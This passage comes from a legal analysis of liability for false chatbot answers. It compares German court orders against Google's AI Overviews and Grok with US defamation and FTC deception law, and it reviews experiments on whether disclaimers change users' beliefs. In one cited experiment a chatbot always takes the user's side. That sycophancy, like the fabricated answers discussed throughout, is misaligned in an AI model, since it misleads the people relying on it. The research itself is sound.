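Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach of the order. As in the Hamm case, changing the output was not enough to avoid the order. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the company contested the ruling, and ASIS International (2026) reports that it planned to appeal. No court appears to have decided an appeal by early December.

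The Regional Court of Hamburg had already taken a similar view of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to users publicly from its own account on the social network X. One reply falsely stated that Campact, a German campaigning association, received taxpayers' money. In an interim order of 23 September 2025 (324 O 461/25), the court treated the reply as xAI's own statement and barred the company from repeating it. The order is short and contains much less than the Munich judgment on how generated text differs from search results. But because the reply came from an account in the chatbot's name, it was harder to present as someone else's words.

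### Why Georgia and Munich reached different results

The two courts would probably have disagreed less if each had heard the other's case. The Munich publishers could have brought a much stronger case in Georgia than Walters did. As private companies, they would probably have needed to prove only negligence. They had also warned Google, and the answer was addressed to an ordinary searcher who had no real legal complaint to check it against. But they would have had to prove the accusations false, at least if the court considered the subject a matter of public concern, whereas in Munich Google had to support them. They would also have needed evidence of what Google should have done and, for compensation, evidence of harm, and the Munich judgment mentions no lost customers.

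Walters could have asked a German court for an order against repetition without proving negligence or loss, but he might still have had difficulty getting one. The Munich judges stressed that the overviews contained no hint of unreliability, whereas Riehl had received a reply from ChatGPT that it could not open the document. A German judge might decide that the whole conversation gave Riehl reason to distrust the summary.

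Much of the difference therefore comes from the remedy. German law does require intent or negligence for damages, and the Munich ruling does not establish that Google owes the publishers compensation. American courts are reluctant to ban speech in advance, particularly before a final finding that it is false, so American claimants mostly seek money. Since 1974, the Supreme Court has barred states from imposing defamation liability on publishers and broadcasters without some fault.

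The courts also assumed different readers. Cason considered how a journalist would read the output, given everything he knew and the warnings he had received. The Munich judges assumed a reasonable but hurried searcher who reads a self-contained answer and has no reason to open the links. Their assumption seems closer to how people behave with an AI Overview, and Wolf River's customers cancelled contracts because of an Overview. But the Munich judges cited no study of searchers, and an American defendant could offer evidence that its users do check.

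### What carries over to consumer deception

Courts can borrow the German reasoning on whose statement a chatbot's answer is. The Munich court reached the same result for a search tool under reputation law as the Hamm court had for a support bot under competition law. This agreement strengthens the case for treating the false deadline in case B as the developer's own statement.

The link to trade would still be in dispute, because defamation law does not require one. The Munich court's remark that AI search is mainly a commercial activity gives the man in case B some support, but the judges made that remark while weighing Google's freedom of expression. They were not deciding whether consumer law applied.

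Defamation law and Section 5 both consider how a reasonable reader would understand an answer, but the FTC looks at a larger group of readers. A defamation claim like Walters's depends on the people who received the statement, and his Georgia case failed partly because the only recipient, a journalist, did not believe it. One sceptical reader would prove little under Section 5, because the FTC can rely on a significant minority of reasonable customers whom the same kind of answer would mislead. Cason's reasoning is still useful to a developer whose chatbot attaches a specific warning to the answer itself, such as a note that it could not open the file.

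Defamation's fault requirement does not apply under Section 5. OpenAI defeated Walters partly by showing how hard it tried to prevent fabrication, but the same kind of evidence would not excuse the shoe shop in case A or the 98% claim in case D. Section 5 does not require actual malice either, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading claims about what a business sells.

A state can avoid having to prove fault under its consumer law only if the false claim is commercial. If it used that law to penalise a developer for a chatbot's false answer about a politician, the developer would argue that the state was in effect punishing defamation, and a court would have good reason to require the same proof of fault as defamation law does.

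### The accountant and her competitors

In case C, the claim that the accountant stole from clients is a clear statement of fact about her professional conduct, and it is false. Because she is a private person, an American court would normally require her to prove negligence rather than actual malice. The user had no court file to check the answer against, so much of what helped OpenAI in *Walters* is absent here.

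It is harder for her to find out who saw the answer. If she typed the question herself, nobody else received the statement in that chat. She needs either a client who saw it, as Wolf River had, or the developer's records. A written complaint quoting the exact text would also help. It gives the developer a chance to fix the error, and if the chatbot repeats the accusation a month later, she can argue that a careful company would have stopped it.

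Some states presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime or of dishonesty at work. Tennessee requires proof of harm, but Adams noted in *Starbuck* that emotional distress can be enough. When a statement involves a matter of public concern, the Constitution also requires actual malice before a court may presume damages. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a local accountant's supposed conviction is a matter of public concern.

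In Germany she could seek an injunction without proving negligence, and the developer would probably have to provide evidence for the accusation. She could also rely on data-protection law, which the Munich publishers could not do because it protects only individuals, not companies.

Consumer-protection law offers her little on these facts, because the answer did not influence a purchase. That changes if a prospective client asks the chatbot on a rival accounting firm's website how the firm compares with her practice, and the bot falsely answers that she has a conviction for theft. The statement then promotes the rival's services by misleading a customer and damaging a competitor, and it could easily decide which accountant the client hires.

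Germany's UWG forbids businesses from spreading damaging factual claims about a competitor unless they can prove them true. In the United States, the accountant could sue under the Lanham Act, which covers false statements about another business's services or commercial activities in "commercial advertising or promotion". Many courts apply those words only to statements that reach a substantial part of the relevant market. One chat would probably not qualify, but giving the same answer to hundreds of prospective clients might.

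A general chatbot's developer does not compete with accountants, so neither of these claims fits it well. Some states have a broader rule. Minnesota's deceptive trade practices statute forbids a business to disparage another's goods, services or business with false statements of fact. A claimant can get an injunction without being a competitor or proving lost profits or intent to deceive. Read literally, the statute covers a false AI search answer that drives away a solar contractor's customers. Google could reply that it was not selling anything through the answer, and that a company should not be able to avoid the constitutional fault rules by relabeling its defamation claim as a deceptive practices claim.

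## Whether a disclaimer is enough

OpenAI and Google have both cited their disclaimers when sued over false answers. A disclaimer is a notice meant to limit what customers believe or rely on. Whether it protects a company depends on the kind of notice and the legal claim the company faces.

### Four kinds of notice

Chatbot companies use four devices, which reach customers at different moments.

| Device | Example | When the customer sees it |
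|---|---|---|
| Clause in the terms of service | Output is not a "sole source of truth or factual information" (OpenAI) | At sign-up, if at all |
| Standing line near the text box | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | In every chat, whatever the question |
| Warning attached to a risky answer | "I am not qualified to give medical advice" | With that answer |
| Uncertainty in the answer itself | "It may be a year, but I'm not sure" | While reading the answer |

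Google and Anthropic display standing disclaimers similar to OpenAI's in Gemini and Claude, and DeepSeek promised Italy's competition authority a permanent banner. The same disclaimer appears whether a user asks for a birthday poem or asks about a drug dose. Customers who speak to a chatbot by telephone never see one, because there is no text box to put it under.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies in many situations to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, but it does not require them to warn that the machine can make errors.

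### When a disclosure prevents deception

Under American law, a disclosure prevents deception only if customers notice it, understand it, and form a different overall impression because of it. The best-known statement of the rule is in *Removatron v. FTC* (1989), a decision of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Removatron advertised its machine as removing hair permanently, without adequate scientific evidence. The judges held that a qualification must be "sufficiently prominent and unambiguous to change the apparent meaning of the claims". They reasoned that a weaker one is likely to confuse customers by giving them contradictory messages. In *FTC v. Direct Marketing Concepts* (2010), the same court applied the rule to infomercials that promoted dietary supplements as treatments for cancer and other diseases, and found that the disclaimers did not protect the sellers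 from liability.

Even a frank disclaimer can fail to prevent deception. The supermarket chain Giant Food compared its prices with a "manufacturer's list" price, and explained in small type that shops in the area did not necessarily charge that price. The FTC still found the comparison deceptive in 1962, because readers would take the list price as the usual price. The agency added in its 1983 policy statement that many people read only the headline, so accurate text further down may not correct a misleading one. FTC staff went further in a 2013 guide to online advertising, writing that a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot cure a false one. If the disclosure contradicts the claim, the company has to change the claim.

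Whether a disclaimer is adequate therefore depends on the claim it accompanies. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is adequate for an advertisement offering help with drafting letters. It would not be enough beside DoNotPay's promise of "perfectly valid legal documents", because it would contradict that promise in the way the First Circuit described.

The FTC's 2026 draft policy on AI accuracy would hold AI companies to this standard. According to the law firm FKKS (2026), a disclaimer buried in the terms of service would not be enough under the draft, and a one-time notice that later moves into fine print would probably be inadequate. The further a company's practice departs from what users expect, the more persistent and visible the notice would have to be. Users form those expectations from the product as well as the advertising. Sayyed, who criticizes much of the draft, thinks this part is consistent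 with existing law.

The draft applies this standard to hidden aims rather than fabrication, but the comparison is fair because customers' belief that a chatbot's factual answers are usually right has the same origins. A disclaimer under the text box is persistent, but it is much less prominent than a detailed answer in the middle of the screen, and customers can't tell from it how often the chatbot makes mistakes or on which subjects.

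### Reliance and damages

A company may use a disclaimer to prevent deception, to show that a particular person should not have relied on an answer, or to limit by contract what it has to pay. Each use has its own legal test, so a disclaimer can work for one purpose and fail for another.

Reliance depends on what one person knew and did. OpenAI's warnings helped it in *Walters*, where the only reader was a sceptical journalist, but they would do less against the FTC. A judge may decide that a claimant with a lot at stake was careless to ignore a notice, even if the notice was too weak to change the impression most customers take away. Companies should not count on this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a research review (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as evidence that disclosure gives an organisation only limited protection.

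Under contract law, however, terms can bind customers who never read them, if they had fair notice and clicked to accept. OpenAI's standard American terms have long capped its liability at $100 or the customer's payments over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Suppose the man in case B pays $20 a month and loses a dismissal claim worth $20,000. If the cap holds, he can recover at most $240. The same clause does almost nothing to prevent deception, because very few customers read it and it cannot change what the rest believe.

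The cap may not apply to every claim. California's Civil Code voids contract terms that exempt a business from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that this rule also covers caps on damages for wilful injury. Customers also cannot sign away their rights under the state's Consumer Legal Remedies Act. The cap is more likely to limit a claim for ordinary negligence. In Germany, a business cannot use standard terms to exclude liability to consumers for gross negligence or for negligent bodily injury.

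None of these terms binds a regulator. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), an employee had agreed to take disputes with his employer to private arbitration. The US Supreme Court held that a federal agency could still sue the employer, and seek money for him, because the agency had never signed the agreement. Similarly, the FTC or a state attorney general enforces a public ban on deception, and a customer cannot waive it for them. A developer could owe the man in case B no more than $240 and still face a court order and a state's civil penalties over the same answers.

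### Experiments on general warnings

If customers form the same beliefs with a warning as without one, the warning has not changed the net impression. Researchers have run several tests of whether warnings change people's beliefs, two of them using the wording of ChatGPT's own warning.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases and then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was right. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not. But the students were already sceptical, giving the advice about half the weight that people typically give an adviser in such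 experiments, so the warning had little trust to reduce. The trial also could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

Members of the public are a better guide to how a reasonable customer would respond to a disclaimer. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) recruited 603 American adults for *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* and had most of them read a one-sided ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics. One group then saw the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Their trust in AI was not significantly lower than that of people who saw no warning, and the article influenced their reasoning just as much. A third group first read a 174-word explanation of how AI systems become biased and invent things. The explanation reduced their trust in AI but not the article's influence on them.

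Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found a similar gap in a larger experiment. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took the user's side, with a banner displayed above the chat throughout. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly, by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to make amends. The results do not rule out a small benefit, and flattery may be harder to resist than a false date. Ibrahim and colleagues treat hallucination warnings as an open question.

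These experiments tested persuasion and judgment rather than a simple factual answer about a refund or a deadline. Still, they show that people can trust a chatbot less in general and go on using what it has just told them. Blanchard and colleagues reach the same view in their review of other studies, where general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures companies can easily adopt. They add that the company posting the warning usually also advertises its chatbot as reliable, which can remove the doubt the warning is meant to create.

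Disclaimers probably become less effective with repetition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports, citing a 2023 OpenAI document, that users can become desensitised to them. A disclaimer can also reassure people. In interviews for *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, most participants said that a voice assistant's disclaimer reminded them to be careful, but some found the device more credible with one because "real companies always have a disclaimer".

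### Warnings tied to the answer

The best result for disclaimers comes from an experiment that attached one to each answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and to count the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might lack context.

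A good warning should make people reject bad advice but not good advice. The researchers therefore divided the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. On the logic questions, the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio. The other two methods, highlighting words the model was unsure about and leaving out the final answer, did not. In the jar task, the disclaimer made people give the advice less weight but did not help them choose better between good and bad advice.

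The difference makes sense, because a careful reader can work through a logic question again but cannot open the photographed jar to check the answer. Most customers with a legal or medical question are closer to the reader looking at the jar, unless the warning directs them to a source they can check. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues caution that the effect may fade as people get used to the reminder.

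Specific information appears to help more. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people became better at spotting an AI system's errors, across three kinds of task, after reading where it tended to fail. In a second experiment with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues followed the economics article with a 77-word correction of its content. The correction reduced the article's influence, and adding an explanation of AI's weaknesses made that influence statistically indistinguishable from zero. A developer cannot correct a fabrication it has not detected, but if its own tests show that its chatbot often gets legal deadlines wrong, it can warn users about that.

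A warning on individual answers also has to appear on the answers that need it. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten invented eye emergencies. How often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case carried a disclaimer had almost no correlation with how often they were potentially harmful, so users could not have relied on a missing disclaimer as a sign of safety.

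Hedges in the answer itself have the same weakness if the model hedges at random, and readers may not notice them. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people fifteen medical chats. Participants generally considered the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. The chats differed in several ways, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. The wording experiments described earlier found larger effects from blunt first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure".

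### The decline of medical disclaimers

Developers have kept their standing disclaimers, but their models have mostly stopped attaching warnings to medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from five developers on 500 common health questions, asking each question three times. It counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

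| Year of model release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The fall is real but less uniform than these averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which attached disclaimers to 81% of its mental-health answers but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, so the drug rate had almost no room to fall. For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure does not match their own results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to 69% of its answers about chest X-rays and 26–27% of those about skin and mammograms. The average across the four 2025 models is about 10%.

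*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a 2026 replication, but it covers only mental health. The study collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 invented cases. The questions were written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person affected. Only 11% of the answers included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified, and 21 of the models included one less than 2% of the time. This supports the finding that such disclaimers are now rare in most models.

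Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across model generations, which does not support a steady decline in disclaimers across the industry. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus attached a disclaimer to 91% of its answers, and xAI's Grok 4.3 to more than half of its answers for patients and relatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro included one in about 60% of answers for patients and relatives, while the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a warning in 81% of mental-health answers in the earlier study, but in only 12% of answers to patients in theirs. The wording of the question and what researchers count as a disclaimer can evidently change the result a great deal.

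Both teams tested the models directly, without the companies' apps, so they did not measure disclaimers that the apps always display. Most models still refer people elsewhere, and in the 2026 audit, 95% of answers to patients and relatives recommended consulting a professional. For someone asking about a symptom, that advice may be more useful than being told that a chatbot is not a doctor.

The decline in disclaimers therefore does not show that developers are deceiving users. Sharma and colleagues also found that models with better diagnostic accuracy on images tended to include fewer disclaimers, so some of the decline may reflect better products. But in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that dropping warnings makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more.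 If a developer's internal documents showed that it had removed an effective warning for that reason, a regulator could use them as evidence of how the warning had affected customers' beliefs.

### The defence that everyone is warned

The developers' best argument is that anyone who uses a chatbot must know it makes mistakes. Every chat carries a disclaimer, the press often reports fabrications, and most users have seen a wrong answer themselves. On this view, a customer who acts on an important answer without checking it has accepted a known risk.

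A disclaimer can give a user good reason to check an answer even if it doesn't identify which answers are false. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of checking. If a wrong deadline would lose someone a $20,000 dismissal claim, and calling an adviser costs $50 in time and fees, the call is worth making whenever the chance that the deadline is wrong exceeds 0.25%, or 1 in 400. Anyone who has read that the chatbot makes mistakes should assume a higher risk than that.

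The same calculation gives a different result for small purchases. If a customer could lose $60 on a pair of shoes and values the effort of finding and reading the returns policy at $2, checking is worthwhile only if the bot is wrong more than about 3% of the time. The disclaimer under the text box doesn't state how often the bot is wrong, so she can't tell whether to check. The company is in a much better position to find out the error rate.

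Even for the legal deadline, the defence overlooks that the false answer makes a late check look safe. A man who believes he has a year may intend to call an adviser but see no need to do so this month, and "Check important info" includes no warning to check soon. Knowing the general risk also gives little protection to someone reading a plausible answer. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. If trained doctors can be misled on their own subject, a customer with no legal training is not obviously unreasonable for believing an invented statute.

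People use chatbots for legal and medical questions largely to avoid the time and cost of asking someone else. A developer that promotes its chatbot for those questions, and then argues that users should have asked someone else, is relying on a disclaimer that withdraws much of what it advertised. The Hamm court made a similar point when it rejected Aesthetify's argument that customers know AI makes mistakes. This objection is weaker against a developer that promotes its chatbot only for drafting and brainstorming, because its warning is consistent with its advertising.

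The two sides are partly answering different legal questions. In a negligence case, a court can decide that a sensible person would have made the call and hold the man responsible for not making it. In a deception case, the main evidence is what reasonable people believe after seeing the answer and the warning together. If a survey showed that 30% of them still took the one-year deadline as settled, the FTC would have the significant minority it needs, and the developer could not defend itself merely by saying they should have paid more attention to the warning.

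### The shoe shop, the deadline and the 98% claim

In case A, a clause in the shop's terms that "chatbot answers are not binding" would not change what the customer believes when she buys. A standing line that the chatbot can make mistakes would do little more. She asked the shop about its own policy and received an express promise, and the line gives her no reason to think that this particular promise is wrong. Air Canada lost in *Moffatt* even though its chatbot's answer contained a link to the correct policy.

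A warning attached to the answer could help the shop if it identified which source to trust, for example "Our returns page overrides anything I tell you. Please read it before you buy", with a link. That would make her reliance on the bot's answer much harder to defend. The FTC could still object that a disclosure cannot cure a false promise, and might ask why the bot did not quote the page. The shop would be safest if the bot said it was not sure whether worn shoes qualified and gave her the link, because then there would be no promise to correct. A cap on damages would hardly matter, since she only wants the price of the shoes.

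The notice in case B probably does not prevent deception on its own. It is general, while the answer gives an exact deadline and names a statute, and the experiments provide little evidence that a general notice changes how people act on a specific answer. The notice could still defeat a negligence claim by making his reliance on the answer look unreasonable. A clause in the terms adds little to either argument, but it could limit a successful negligence claim to $240.

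A better warning would name the danger: "Time limits for dismissal claims can be very short. I have not checked this one, so contact an adviser today." If it appeared with the answer, it would probably prevent deception and make it hard for the user to prove reasonable reliance. "Consult a lawyer" at the end of every legal answer would be weaker, since the user could read it as advice for later. Expressing uncertainty in the answer itself would work about as well as the specific warning if it clearly applied to the deadline, but not if the chatbot hedged the introduction and then stated the deadline as certain.

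No disclaimer is enough in case D, and the developer has to take the 98% out of the advertisement. The standing line that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't correct the claim, because a chatbot that is right 98% of the time also makes mistakes. Warnings attached to answers and uncertainty expressed within them come too late for customers who have already paid. A clause in the terms that "accuracy may vary" is fine print and cannot correct a contrary headline. Even adding the true figure of 81% in small type below the 98% would only leave readers with two conflicting numbers.
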